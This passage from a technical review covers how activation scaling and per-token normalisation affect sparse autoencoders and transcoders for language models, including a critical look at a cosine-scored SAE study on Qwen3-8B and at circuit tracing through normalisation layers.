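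Standardised coordinates need a similar step. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) take the mean and standard deviation from the first buffer of activations, which holds about 262,000 tokens. After training, they fold both into the weights, rescale the decoder directions to norm one, and adjust the encoder to compensate. If each coordinate has its own standard deviation, this changes the directions as well as the latent values. With standard deviations of (1, 10), a latent with decoder direction (1, 0) keeps both its direction and its values. The direction (0.6, 0.8) becomes (0.6, 8), which has norm 8.02, so rescaling it to norm one changes a latent value of 0.5 to about 4.

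Folding fixes the SAE's thresholds in the raw units of one model, and a fine-tuned version of that model may have different norms. Lieberum and colleagues applied SAEs from the base version of Gemma 2 9B to the instruction-tuned version, on text that version had generated, and tried rescaling its activations to match the base model's norms. Rescaling lowered L0 but made the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction very slightly worse, so a difference in overall norm was evidently not what limited the transfer.

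### Dictionaries that cover several layers

With separate SAEs, a badly chosen constant affects only one layer. When one SAE trains on several layers, unscaled activations give the layers with larger norms more weight in the training error. If a single SAE received equal numbers of raw vectors from layers 9, 18 and 27 of Qwen3-8B, layer 27 would supply about 93 percent of the total squared norm and layer 9 about 2 percent. The SAE could reconstruct layer 9 very poorly and still have a low total error. Dividing each layer's vectors by that layer's own constant gives each layer a third of the total, while dividing all three by one shared constant would leave the shares unchanged.

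Lawson and colleagues trained their multi-layer SAE on FVU instead of plain squared error, because squared error would have given more weight to the layers with the largest activations. They also standardised each vector separately before the encoder, which goes further than scaling by one constant per layer.

Every term in the loss that contains a squared error needs the same scaling. Lawson and colleagues left one such term in raw units, an auxiliary loss meant to revive dead latents by training them to reconstruct the remaining error. In Pythia-70m, the error at the last layer rose when more latents were dead. They attribute this to the effect of that layer's large activations on the auxiliary loss.

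They also considered joining a token's vectors from all layers into one long vector, so that a single set of latents would describe every layer together. They dropped the idea because it would have hidden how latents change with depth. In that design, scaling would affect the encoder as well as the loss, since each latent's value is a sum over layers:

f = φ(w₁·x₁/C₁ + w₂·x₂/C₂ + … + b)

Without the constants, the layer with the longest vectors would tend to determine which latents activate.

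In the joined design, folding divides the encoder weights for layer l by C_l and multiplies that layer's decoder weights by C_l. The latent itself cannot be multiplied by a single constant, because it serves several layers with different constants. In the multi-layer SAE of Lawson and colleagues, all layers share one set of weights. If it used JumpReLU and one constant per layer, the weights could stay shared after folding, but each layer would need its own biases and thresholds.

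Poduval and colleagues use one constant per layer in ReSAE, where each later SAE learns only what a linear map from the previous selected layer fails to predict. If r is this prediction error, the constant is

σ = √(average of ‖r‖² / d + ε)

The SAE trains on r/σ. To reconstruct the full activation, ReSAE multiplies the SAE's output by σ and adds the linear prediction from the earlier layer's reconstruction. σ has to be computed from r because r can be much shorter than the activation, and the ratio of their lengths differs from layer to layer.

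Relative error then depends on whether it is measured against the SAE's own target or the full activations. If the linear map explains 80 percent of a layer's variance, an SAE that misses 20 percent of the remainder misses only 4 percent of the total, before adding any error inherited from the earlier layer. In Pythia-1.4B, the SAEs explained 70 to 83 percent of the variance in their own targets, while the complete reconstructions explained a larger share of the variance in the full activations.

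### What scaling makes comparable

After scaling, a penalty, threshold or bandwidth corresponds to the same fraction of a typical vector at every layer. Lieberum and colleagues could therefore use one learning rate and one bandwidth for all of Gemma Scope. Scaling doesn't guarantee the same L0 at every layer, because one layer's activations may need more directions than another's. In the GPT-2 runs, L0 still varied with depth after the penalty was adjusted for the norm. Researchers who need equal L0 across layers still have to tune the penalty for each layer or use TopK.

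Scaling also makes squared errors comparable across layers by expressing them as fractions of the mean squared norm. FVU instead divides the error by the variance around the mean activation. If the mean activation accounts for half of the mean squared norm, a scaled error of 0.05 corresponds to an FVU of 0.10. This difference matters when comparing published collections, because He et al. define explained variance relative to the squared norm without subtracting the mean. An SAE with that error would score 95 percent by their definition and 90 percent by the usual one.

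Equal relative errors can have very different effects on the model. Lieberum and colleagues found that FVU was roughly the same for residual-stream, MLP and attention SAEs, but that delta loss was consistently higher for the residual stream. They attributed this to one block's output usually being a small part of the stream. If the stream has norm 400 and an MLP block adds a vector of norm 20, a 10 percent error has norm 40 in the stream but norm 2 in the MLP output. Scaling the stream and the MLP output to norm 1 for training makes these errors equal, but the difference returns when the reconstructions go back into the model.

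Scaling also does not match latents across layers. Two latents with a scaled value of 0.5, one at layer 9 and one at layer 27, each contribute half the length of a typical vector at their layer. But they may represent unrelated things, and one may strongly affect the block that follows it while the other has hardly any effect.

Scaling by one constant per layer preserves the relative sizes of token activations within that layer, so tokens with larger activation norms still count for more in the squared error, whichever convention sets the constant.

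## Normalising every token separately

Per-token normalisation removes the differences in length that a single constant leaves in place. The researcher records the raw residual stream, x, and the SAE divides each vector by its own norm before encoding it:

y = x / ‖x‖

This is RMSNorm without its gain, up to a constant factor. Since RMS(x) equals ‖x‖ / √d, the rescaled vector from earlier, r = x / RMS(x), is √d times y. For example, (1, 5, 7) has norm 8.66, so y is (0.12, 0.58, 0.81), and multiplying y by √3 gives (0.2, 1, 1.4) again.

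The SAE learns to reconstruct y. If the researcher keeps the norm aside, multiplying the SAE's output ŷ by it leads back to the raw stream:

x̂ = ‖x‖ · ŷ

The division also changes the training loss:

‖y − ŷ‖² = ‖x − x̂‖² / ‖x‖²

When each vector is scaled to unit norm, a 10 percent error gives a squared error of 0.01 at every token. On raw vectors, it gives 25 at a token of norm 50 and 1,600 at a token of norm 400. In the earlier example of a 1,024-token sequence, where the first token was 50 times as long as the others, scaling reduces that token's share of the total squared norm from 71 percent to 0.1 percent.

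Since this step applies no gain, one dictionary can serve every later block, but an outlier coordinate like Bird-MAE's survives the division.

### OpenAI's 2024 recipe

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained TopK SAEs on the residual streams of GPT-2 small and of models in the GPT-4 family. They subtracted the mean of each vector's coordinates and scaled the result to norm one, which is equivalent to applying LayerNorm without its gain and bias, then dividing by √d. They also computed reconstruction errors on these normalised vectors.

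Gao and colleagues used this recipe to train their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents, on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations. Only 7 percent of the latents were dead. They credit this low share to starting the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and to an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents on the remaining error, so the result isn't evidence that the normalisation helped. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (Ayonrinde, 2024) used the same preprocessing at layer 6 of GPT-2 small.

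To measure the effect on the model's predictions, a researcher has to put the reconstruction back into the stream, which means undoing both steps in reverse order:

1. Multiply the reconstruction by the norm of the centred vector.
2. Add the mean back to every coordinate.

For (1, 5, 7), the mean is 4.33 and the centred vector is (−3.33, 0.67, 2.67), with norm 4.32. Dividing by the norm gives the SAE's input, (−0.77, 0.15, 0.62). Multiplying this input by 4.32 and adding 4.33 to each entry recovers the original vector.

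Forgetting the first step is a serious mistake, although the next block still computes its usual output because it normalises its input anyway. The problem arises when that output is added to the stream. If the output has norm 20 and is at right angles to a stream that now has norm 1, adding it turns the stream by 87 degrees, leaving little of its original direction.

Forgetting to add the mean back is harmless in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, but changes the computation in models that use RMSNorm, such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma. For those models, it is simpler not to subtract the mean at all.

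A reconstruction can also be too short. If it captures 80 percent of the squared norm and the error is at right angles to it, its norm is √0.8, or about 0.89, so the restored vector will be about 11 percent too short. Rescaling ŷ to norm one before multiplying would correct the length.

Such SAEs have a small advantage in delta loss over a raw-stream SAE with the same L0, because the saved norm and mean are exact numbers that the latents didn't have to encode. Measuring error on normalised vectors also gives every token equal weight. If nine tokens of norm 50 each lose 10 percent of their squared norm and one token of norm 500 loses half, the loss is 14 percent of the total squared norm on normalised vectors but 47 percent on raw ones.

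### Scoring latents by angle

Naihin and Stambler normalise only what the encoder uses to score its latents. An ordinary encoder takes the inner product of the activation and an encoder direction w, which equals ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos(x, w). Their cosine-scored SAE fixes the norm of each encoder direction at one and replaces ‖x‖ with a learned power of the norm:

sᵢ = e^b · ‖x_c‖^a · cos(x_c, wᵢ) + b_enc,ᵢ

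Here x_c is the activation minus the decoder bias, and a and b are learned parameters. When a = 0, the score depends only on the angle, and when a = 1, it is an inner product again. At a fixed angle, increasing the norm from 50 to 400 multiplies the score by 8 if a = 1, but by only 1.7 if a = 0.26.

In one version, all latents share a single exponent, while in the other, each latent's exponent is a shared base plus its own offset. The decoder and loss are unchanged, so these SAEs, unlike OpenAI's, still have to reproduce the raw vector at full length.

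Even with a = 0, the norm can affect the score slightly, because the SAE subtracts its decoder bias before it normalises. With a bias of (1, 0) and an activation of (2, 1), the difference is (1, 1), at 45 degrees to the first axis. Doubling the activation to (4, 2) gives a difference of (3, 2), at 34 degrees. OpenAI's recipe normalises first and subtracts the bias afterwards, so doubling the activation does not change the result.

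A token's norm matters especially under BatchTopK, the selection rule in their main runs. As *BatchTopK a simple improvement for TopK SAEs* explains, training keeps the largest values across a whole batch instead of a fixed number per token. With 2,048 tokens and an average of 80 latents each, the batch keeps 163,840 values, and tokens with large norms can account for far more than 80 each. After training, a single threshold replaces the ranking, so tokens with large norms still tend to activate more latents under an inner-product score.

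### Results on Qwen3-8B

The main comparison used layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, 500 million tokens of web text and 65,536 latents. All the SAEs explained about 77 percent of the variance (an FVU of 0.23) and preserved the model's predictions almost equally well. They differed in sparse probing, a test from the benchmark suite SAEBench. For each of eight labelled datasets, the test measures how accurately a classifier can predict the label from the single most useful latent.

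| | Standard | Shared exponent | Exponent per latent | Norm restored after decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.770 | 0.769 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Probing accuracy, one latent | 0.667 | 0.808 | 0.813 | 0.783 |
| Probing accuracy, five latents | 0.789 | 0.891 | 0.883 | 0.805 |
| Dead latents | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.3% |
| Learned exponent | none | 0.258 | 0.076 on average | none |

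The single-latent figures for the first three designs are averages over three training runs, whose results varied by about 0.01 or less. Telling languages apart improved most, from 0.644 to 0.992 with an exponent per latent, and telling programming languages apart improved from 0.515 to 0.813. Without those two datasets, the gap was still 9.1 points.

Naihin and Stambler attribute the gap to tokens whose activations have large norms. On the quarter of tokens with the largest norms, the standard SAE's reconstructions had 9.5 times the norm of the real activations, and its variance explained was −184. A value of zero would be no better than predicting the mean activation. With the learned exponents, variance explained on these tokens was 0.33 and 0.25.

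These figures are hard to reconcile with the overall result. If a reconstruction is 9.5 times as long as the original vector, its error is at least 8.5 times the vector's norm, and its squared error is at least 72 times the squared norm. The longest quarter of tokens holds at least a quarter of the total squared norm. If the ratio applied throughout that quarter, the total squared error would be at least 18 times the total squared norm, and the SAE could not explain 77 percent of the variance on the same tokens. Naihin and Stambler point out that the variance within the quarter is small, which could make −184 look worse than it is but doesn't explain the ratio of 9.5. The two results presumably come from different tokens or evaluation settings.

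A few extreme tokens may cause much of the problem. An appendix links the latents found only in the standard SAE to a mean norm of 9,689, 48 times the average. Norms that large suggest massive activations, which Sun and colleagues found in most layers of Qwen3-8B. The study's listed training settings include no filter for first tokens, so leaving out the first position and any other attention sinks might fix part of the problem without a new encoder.

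### Whether the standard SAE lacks the latents

Naihin and Stambler argue that the standard SAE uses most of its dictionary to detect long tokens and never learns many of the latents that help with probing. They matched 8,661 latents between the standard and cosine SAEs by pairing those that had similar decoder directions and were active on the same tokens. When they restricted both SAEs to the matched latents, the probing gap shrank from 14.9 points to 2.0. The longest quarter of tokens accounted for 86 percent of the unmatched standard latents' activations, compared with 57 percent for the unmatched cosine latents.

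But the matching test may miss real counterparts, because two latents with the same direction can have poorly correlated values if one grows with the norm and the other doesn't. In a sample of 1,000 latents, 31 percent had a counterpart with a similar decoder direction, whereas about 13 percent of the standard latents passed both tests.

Another of their experiments suggests that many of the useful directions are already present in the standard SAE. They trained both kinds of SAE on 50 million tokens and then exchanged the scoring rules without changing the weights:

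| Weights trained with | Scored with | Variance explained | Probing accuracy, one latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner product | Inner product | 0.709 | 0.694 |
| Inner product | Cosine score | 0.599 | 0.763 |
| Cosine score | Cosine score | 0.707 | 0.766 |
| Cosine score | Inner product | 0.612 | 0.698 |

Probing accuracy followed the scoring rule almost exactly. The standard SAE's encoder must have had the relevant directions for it to reach 0.763. But the gap in this experiment was only 7 points, so the larger gap after 500 million tokens could still come partly from different latents. Exchanging the scores also made the reconstructions much worse, so it isn't a practical shortcut.

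The results with per-token TopK support this. When every token gets exactly 80 latents, a token's norm multiplies all its scores equally and, apart from biases, can't change which latents are selected. The cosine score still raised probing accuracy from 0.731 to 0.802. Part of this gain may come from the encoder directions, whose norms the standard SAE doesn't constrain. But fixing those norms at one while keeping the inner product lowered accuracy to 0.645. Some of the cosine score's advantage may therefore come from the values that the classifier receives. Dividing a standard SAE's latent values by each token's norm before fitting the classifier, without changing which latents are selected, would test this directly.

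In the same set of runs, the standard SAE reached 0.530 with BatchTopK and 0.731 with per-token TopK. Changing the score but keeping BatchTopK gave 0.648, a smaller improvement than changing the selection rule. But under per-token TopK, 92 percent of the standard SAE's latents were dead and it explained less of the variance.

Probing also tests only the SAE's encoder. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), an audit of SAEBench, points out that shuffling the decoder directions would not change the score. Naihin and Stambler do have some evidence about the decoder. When they removed the 500 latents most relevant to a concept, the intended effect on the model's outputs was similar for both SAEs (0.44 for the standard one and 0.37 for the cosine one), but the unintended effect was 0.30 for the standard SAE and only 0.017 for the cosine one. This result supports the cosine dictionary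 more directly than probing does.

### How normalised encoders fail

The design went through several failures, most of them at layer 27, where the typical norm is about 407.

| Design | Layer and tokens | Variance explained | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cosine, no learned scale | 27, 5 million | 0.009 | 97% |
| Cosine with one learned scale | 27, 5 million | 0.449 | 76% |
| Separate exponents, no shared base | 27, 50 million | 0.721 | 83.4% |
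| Separate exponents with a shared base | 27, 50 million | 0.772 | 0.4% |
| Shared exponent, encoder directions of any norm | 27, 50 million | 0.614 | 93.2% |
| Norm restored after decoding | 27, 5 million | 0.55 to 0.56 | 0% |
| Norm restored after decoding | 18, 500 million | 0.767 | 4.3% |

With plain cosine, each latent's activation is at most one. If 80 latents are active and the decoder directions have norm one, the reconstruction's norm is at most about 80, or about 9 if the directions are at right angles to each other, which is far below 407. The error in length outweighs the error in direction, and most latents stop receiving useful gradients. The auxiliary loss could not have revived them, because a latent counts as dead only after 10 million tokens and this run had only 5 million.

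A single learned multiplier brings the reconstructions to the right norm on average, but it can't adjust the norm for each token, which a loss on raw vectors requires.

When each latent has its own exponent, some latents happen to receive larger gradients early on, and their exponents rise. Their scores on long tokens then grow, which raises the selection threshold across the whole batch, and other latents stop being selected. About 43,000 of the 65,536 latents died within one 500-step stretch of training. A shared base prevents this by moving all the exponents together at first.

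If the encoder directions can have any norm, the ones with the largest norms fill most of the places. This brings back the original problem, now caused by the weights instead of the activations.

**Restoring the norm.** The last two rows use a different solution. The SAE scores latents by cosine alone, decodes them, and then gives the result the length of the centred activation:

x̂ = ‖x_c‖ · v / ‖v‖ + b_dec

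Here v is the sum of the active decoder directions, weighted by their latent values. The latents only have to reconstruct the direction. The dead-latent rates of 97 percent and 4.3 percent come from different layers and very different amounts of training, so they aren't a fair comparison. In a matched test at layer 27 with 5 million tokens, all the SAEs that restored the norm had no dead latents. The others had about 89 percent dead latents and explained only 8 to 14 percent of the variance.

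Restoring the norm also has drawbacks. In one training run, single-latent probing scored 3 points lower than with separate exponents. The SAE also did slightly worse than the mean on the quarter of tokens with the largest norms. The formula forces every reconstruction to full length, even when the SAE has captured little of the content.

### What the learned exponents show

In the main designs, no exponent exceeded 0.5, which Naihin and Stambler take as a sign that training favours direction over length. Exponents did exceed 0.5 in two of the designs that failed at layer 27. The shared exponent rose to 0.62 when the encoder directions could have any norm, and separate exponents without a shared base reached extreme values. Every exponent also started at zero, and a run that started at 1 might settle somewhere else. At layer 27, the average across latents was about 0.01 after 5 million tokens,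 0.11 after 50 million and 0.36 after 500 million, so it may not have finished rising.

A positive exponent may also arise because the decoder is trained to reconstruct raw vectors, so the latent values have to carry some information about length. When Naihin and Stambler measured the error after normalisation instead, the exponent fell to about −0.4.

### Where the advantage shrinks

On Gemma 2 2B, with 9,216 latents and 50 million tokens, the cosine score improved single-latent probing by only 3.4 points. Naihin and Stambler attribute this to the model's small width. Among Qwen3 models, the average gain was 5.3 points at width 2,048, 11.7 at width 2,560 and 9.2 at width 4,096, and dictionary size made little difference. But Gemma 2 2B, at width 2,304, gained less than the narrowest Qwen model. Its post-norm layers may be a better explanation, because they limit extreme values and so leave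 per-token normalisation less to correct.

In three models with LayerNorm, the cosine's advantage disappeared in the deeper layers. One test removed a latent's decoder direction from the residual stream and checked whether the cosine or the inner product better predicted the effect on the model's output. In Pythia-2.8B, the cosine was the better predictor for about 100 percent of latents at layer 8 but only 40 percent at layer 24. Naihin and Stambler suggest that LayerNorm's mean subtraction lets information about the norm through, but they leave the question open. Their suggestion doesn't fit the formula, because doubling a vector leaves LayerNorm's output unchanged, just as with RMSNorm. The test is also a weak guide to probing performance. At layer 9 of Qwen3-8B, the inner product was usually the better predictor, but the cosine SAE had the better probing score.

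The standard SAE did better than the version with separate exponents on only one dataset, sentiment in product reviews, where it scored 0.915 against 0.880. But the version with a shared exponent scored 0.924, and each figure comes from a single run, so these results are weak evidence that sentiment depends on the norm.

The exponents did not make individual latents easier to interpret. Naihin and Stambler had a language model describe 1,000 latents from each SAE and then predict where they would be active. It succeeded for 20.1 percent of latents in the standard SAE, 21.3 percent in the SAE with a shared exponent and 19.2 percent in the SAE with separate exponents. Both kinds of SAE also had a clean latent for each of two obvious concepts, Python code and French text.

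The cosine SAEs were less robust to changes in norm. Multiplying the activations by random factors between 0.5 and 2 during training reduced the variance they explained by 4.5 to 5.8 percent, compared with 1.8 to 3.4 percent for the standard SAE. This could matter when someone applies an SAE to a fine-tuned model with different norms. An SAE that follows OpenAI's recipe would not have this problem, because rescaling x leaves y unchanged and scales the saved norm by the same factor.

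The results don't yet extend to the JumpReLU SAEs of Gemma Scope. Naihin and Stambler tried to train JumpReLU versions for comparison, but L0 stayed in the thousands instead of settling near 80.

### The baseline and replication

Naihin and Stambler describe their training recipe as OpenAI's, apart from BatchTopK and the new score. But in OpenAI's recipe, Gao and colleagues scale every input to norm one, which already stops tokens with large norms from inflating the scores. Naihin and Stambler's baseline evidently omits this step, since their list of settings includes no input scaling and the norms they quote are raw. Their training code uses *dictionary_learning*, an open-source library by Marks, Karvonen and Mueller, which has an option to scale all inputs by one constant, but that would not have changed the tokens' norms relative to one another.

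The study therefore lacks the most informative comparison, a standard encoder trained on unit-norm inputs with the norm kept aside. Some of its experiments test parts of that recipe:

- **Normalising only the loss.** Dividing each token's squared error by its squared norm, with an ordinary encoder, raised single-latent probing from 0.530 to just 0.536. The cosine score reached 0.648.
- **Normalising only the encoder's input.** This left 93.5 percent of latents dead at layer 27, because the decoder still had to produce raw vectors.
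- **Restoring the norm after decoding.** This comes closest to the full recipe, and it achieved most of the improvement in single-latent probing (0.783, compared with 0.667 for the standard SAE and 0.813 for the best cosine version).

The evidence supports removing the norm from the encoder's scores, at least on Qwen3 models, but it doesn't show that a learned exponent is better than normalising each token and saving its norm.

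The size of the gain is also uncertain. For SAEs with the same stated settings (layer 18, 50 million tokens, 65,536 latents and BatchTopK with 80 active), the study reports single-latent accuracies of 0.530, 0.694 and 0.731 for the standard SAE in different experiments. The cosine SAE scored 7 to 12 points higher each time, but the standard SAE's accuracy varied by 20 points across the experiments.

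No independent group appears to have replicated or disputed the result as of early December 2026. Naihin and Stambler did test a standard SAE that other researchers had trained. It had a similar probing score, 0.679, and also reconstructed long tokens poorly, with a variance explained of −136. The comparison suggests that their baseline is typical, but it doesn't test the cosine score. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE latents, lists what is probably the same SAE under Qwen3-8B, while the study used the base version of the model. This mismatch may account for part of the poor reconstruction. The code and the main SAEs are public, so another group could add the missing unit-norm baseline at layer 18.

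## Transcoders and tracing circuits through normalisation layers

An SAE reconstructs the vector it reads, so one recording point settles both its input and its target. A transcoder needs two recording points, because it reads an MLP block's input and predicts the block's output:

f = φ(W_enc · input + b_enc)

predicted output = W_dec f + b_dec

Researchers use transcoders to trace circuits, the chains of latents that lead a model to a prediction. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) explains that this is difficult with SAEs alone because a latent before an MLP block affects a latent after it through very many neurons, and the strength of that effect changes with every input. A transcoder replaces the neurons with a few active latents, each with fixed encoder and decoder directions.

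A transcoder's input can be the raw stream x, the rescaled vector r or the block's normalised input n. In a Gemma model, its target can be the block's output before the post-norm layer (u) or after it (v).

### The input

Reading the raw stream creates a problem for transcoders that SAEs don't have. An MLP block gives the same output for (1, 5, 7) and (2, 10, 14), because its pre-norm layer turns both into the same vector. A ReLU transcoder without biases gives twice as large an output for the second. If the two inputs are equally common, the transcoder's average squared error is lowest when it predicts 0.6 times the correct output for the shorter input and 1.2 times for the longer one. The remaining error is 10 percent of the correct output's squared length. Biases and extra latents can reduce this error, but only by using up part of the dictionary.

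Dunefsky and colleagues avoided the problem by reading the vector after LayerNorm. They trained transcoders on GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, none of which has post-norm layers, so the target was the vector that the MLP adds to the residual stream.

Ge and colleagues trained a transcoder for each of the 12 MLP blocks in GPT-2 small. The input was the raw residual stream just before the block, with every vector scaled to norm √768, as for their SAEs. The scaled vector still contains the mean that LayerNorm would subtract, so the encoder has to learn to ignore it. They divided the error by a measure of each MLP output's spread across its coordinates, so that tokens with small outputs would still count in the loss.

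Some transformers have no separate residual stream vector to record between a layer's attention and MLP blocks. In Pythia, as Dunefsky and colleagues note, both blocks read the same vector.

Software for tracing circuits has to handle these differences. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library that works with transcoders for Gemma 2, Llama and Qwen3 models. Each set of transcoders comes with a configuration file that specifies where they read and write. The library can therefore handle both sets that read the MLP's input and sets that read the mid-layer residual stream, but someone who feeds activations to a transcoder by hand has to check the file first.

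### The Gemma transcoders and their clarification

Lieberum and colleagues trained one suite of transcoders for the MLP blocks of Gemma 2 2B. They folded the pre-MLP gain into the next weights, so the transcoders' input is r, which has norm 48 at every token. They then divided both the input and the target by 48.

Dividing by 48 gives the input a norm of one, but the norm of the target still depends on the post-norm gain. If all the gains in a layer were 0.5, the scaled target would have norm 0.5, and the same L0 penalty would weigh four times as much against the squared error as in a layer with gains of one. Using the same constant for the input and the target does make it easy to fold the constant into the transcoder afterwards, because the encoder weights stay the same. With separate constants, the encoder weights would have to be multiplied by C_target / C_input.

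The paper describes the target as the MLP sublayer's output, which could mean u or v in a model that normalises twice. The download page for the weights, Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-transcoders*, mentions "some discussion regarding the precise input and output points" and gives an equation to clarify them. The target is v, the vector after the post-norm layer, which is added to the stream's value after the attention block to give its value after the MLP block.

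A wrong guess about whether a transcoder predicts the MLP output before or after the post-norm layer can distort what is added to the residual stream. Suppose the MLP block computes u = (1, 5, 7) and the post-norm gains are (1, 2, 0.5). The model should then add v = (0.2, 2, 0.7) to the stream, and a perfect transcoder trained on the post-norm output predicts exactly v. If a researcher inserts this prediction before the post-norm layer, the model normalises it again and adds (0.16, 3.26, 0.28), which is about 50 percent too long and 15 degrees off.

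The input can go wrong too, because these transcoders expect r, whereas the MLP block in a model with unfolded weights receives n.

For Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues trained transcoders on every layer of all five model sizes. These also read the vector just after the pre-MLP RMSNorm, although the paper's notation calls it the pre-MLP residual. They come in two versions, one of which has a skip connection:

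predicted output = W_dec f + b_dec + W_skip · input

The matrix W_skip models the linear part of the MLP block's behaviour, so the latents don't have to. Adding it improved the trade-off between sparsity and FVU, but circuit tracing must also include a path through the block that bypasses the latents. The target is again defined only as the MLP's output, which leaves unclear whether it is taken before or after the post-norm layer. Comparing the transcoder's prediction with what the MLP block adds to the stream shows which.

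| Transcoders | Models | Input | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dunefsky and colleagues | GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B | Vector after LayerNorm | u |
| Ge and colleagues | GPT-2 small | x, with every vector scaled to norm √768 | u |
| Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | r, divided by 48 | v, divided by 48 |
| McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | Vector after the pre-MLP RMSNorm | MLP output |

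### Transcoders compared with MLP SAEs

A researcher can test a transcoder by replacing the MLP block's output with the transcoder's prediction and measuring delta loss, as with an SAE trained on that output. Dunefsky and colleagues found that transcoders performed as well as or better than SAEs at the same sparsity in all three of their models, and the gap seemed to widen in larger models. In Gemma 2 2B, however, Lieberum and colleagues found that transcoders raised the loss more than MLP SAEs with the same L0.

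They suggest four possible reasons:

- Transcoders may cope less well with larger models or newer designs, such as Gemma's gated MLP blocks.
- The JumpReLU activation may help SAEs more than it helps transcoders.
- There may be a mistake in their own transcoder code or in the earlier study's SAE code.
- Other improvements in training may have helped SAEs more.

The last of these looks plausible, because the SAEs in the earlier study were at a disadvantage. Dunefsky and colleagues tuned the learning rate on transcoders and then used it for both. They trained on only 60 million tokens and did nothing to revive dead latents. They acknowledge that better settings might have let the SAEs outperform the transcoders. The Gemma result is also less surprising, since an SAE receives the vector it has to produce, while a transcoder has to compute its output from a different vector.

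The post-norm layer may also contribute, because a transcoder that predicts v has to approximate both the MLP block and the division by RMS(u), which depends on the block's entire output. An SAE on v receives the result of that division as input. One could test this by training a transcoder to predict u and passing its predictions through the model's own post-norm layer.

An SAE on a block's output can't explain how the block produced it, so loss isn't the only consideration. Transcoder and SAE latents also seem about equally easy to interpret. Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 random latents from a transcoder in Pythia-410M and 50 from an SAE on the same block's input, without knowing which were which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder's latents and 38 of the SAE's.

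### Holding the divisor fixed

Suppose a researcher wants to know which earlier parts of the model activated a particular transcoder latent. The stream vector just before its MLP block is a sum of everything written so far:

x = c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + …

The parts include the token embedding, the attention outputs, the contributions of earlier transcoder latents (fᵢdᵢ for latent i) and whatever those transcoders failed to predict. If the latent has encoder direction w and reads r, its score before the bias is

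w·r = (w·c₁ + w·c₂ + w·c₃ + …) / RMS(x)

The numerator is a plain sum, and every term in it has the same divisor. The researcher runs the model once on the prompt, saves RMS(x) and treats it as a constant from then on. The contribution of an earlier latent is then

fᵢ (w·dᵢ) / RMS(x)

The contributions add up exactly to the latent's score. If the transcoder's input is n instead of r, the only change is that g ⊙ w replaces w. LayerNorm's mean subtraction causes no difficulty because it is linear and can be applied to each part separately.

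Dunefsky and colleagues use this method and estimate the constant from the norms of the vector before and after LayerNorm. They describe the ratio as the norm before divided by the norm after. This is presumably a slip, since a constant that multiplies a contribution should be the inverse. For a GPT-2 residual stream vector of norm 100 and a gain of one, the correct multiplier is about 0.28, but the ratio as described gives 3.6.

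Contributions can also travel from one token to another through an attention head. The head's value and output matrices combine into one matrix, W_OV. If the head at token t gives weight a to token s, a latent at s contributes

a · fᵢ (w·W_OV dᵢ) / (RMS(x_s) · RMS(x_t))

The first divisor comes from the attention block's pre-norm layer at the source token, and the second from the MLP block's pre-norm layer at the destination. Researchers usually hold the attention weight a fixed as well, so the calculation can't explain why the head attended to token s.

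Ge and colleagues traced a latent in GPT-2 small that is active inside square brackets. In the text "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4", an earlier latent for the opening bracket contributed about 104 percent of the first latent's value at a "1", 103 percent at the "2" and 314 percent at the "3". Contributions can exceed 100 percent because others are negative. At the "3", which comes just after a closing bracket, a latent for closing brackets lowered the value. On average, 84 percent of the opening bracket's contribution passed through a single attention head.

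### Anthropic's circuit-tracing method

In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic used the same idea to draw a graph of a whole computation. According to Hanna and colleagues, the method holds attention weights and normalisation divisors at their values from the original run. The input to each latent's activation function is then a linear function of the token embeddings and earlier latents. The method also stops gradients at earlier MLP outputs to exclude indirect effects, so one backward pass from a latent gives the direct effect of every earlier node on it.

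The graph also contains error nodes for what the transcoders failed to predict. If much of the influence comes from error nodes, the graph may leave out important steps. Many graphs use cross-layer transcoders, whose latents read one layer's MLP input and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones. McDougall and colleagues compared graphs for one prompt in a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model and found that cross-layer transcoders needed fewer latents than ordinary ones to account for the same share of the influence. Adding skip connections reduced the number for both types.

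The edge weights are exact, but only for a network whose attention weights and normalisation divisors are held fixed. That network matches the real model on the original prompt, but the two can differ once someone removes or changes a latent.

### The error from a frozen divisor

Suppose a stream is made of two perpendicular parts with lengths 3 and 4, so its norm is 5. A latent's encoder direction points along the first part. For simplicity, the normalisation layer in this example divides by the norm instead of the root mean square, so the latent's score is 3/5, or 0.6.

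The second part contributes nothing to the numerator, so the frozen calculation predicts that the score will stay at 0.6 without it. In the real model, removing the second part reduces the stream's norm to 3, and the score rises to 3/3, or 1. If the latent had a threshold of 0.8, removing the second part would activate it, although the graph shows no connection between them.

In general, after removing a part c,

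true score = frozen score × ‖x‖ / ‖x − c‖

This ratio is easy to calculate from a saved stream vector and is often close to one. Removing a part of norm 20, at right angles to the rest, raises the other scores by 9 percent when the whole stream has norm 50, but by only 0.1 percent when it has norm 400. If the part points along the stream, the increases are 67 percent and 5 percent. Freezing is therefore a good approximation when a researcher removes one small latent from a stream with a large norm, and a worse one when they remove many latents together. It fails for massive activations. If one makes up nearly all of a stream of norm 2,500, and the remainder has norm 50, removing it multiplies the other scores by about 50.

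The entropy neurons described earlier affect the prediction mostly by increasing the final divisor, so a graph with frozen divisors captures little of their effect.

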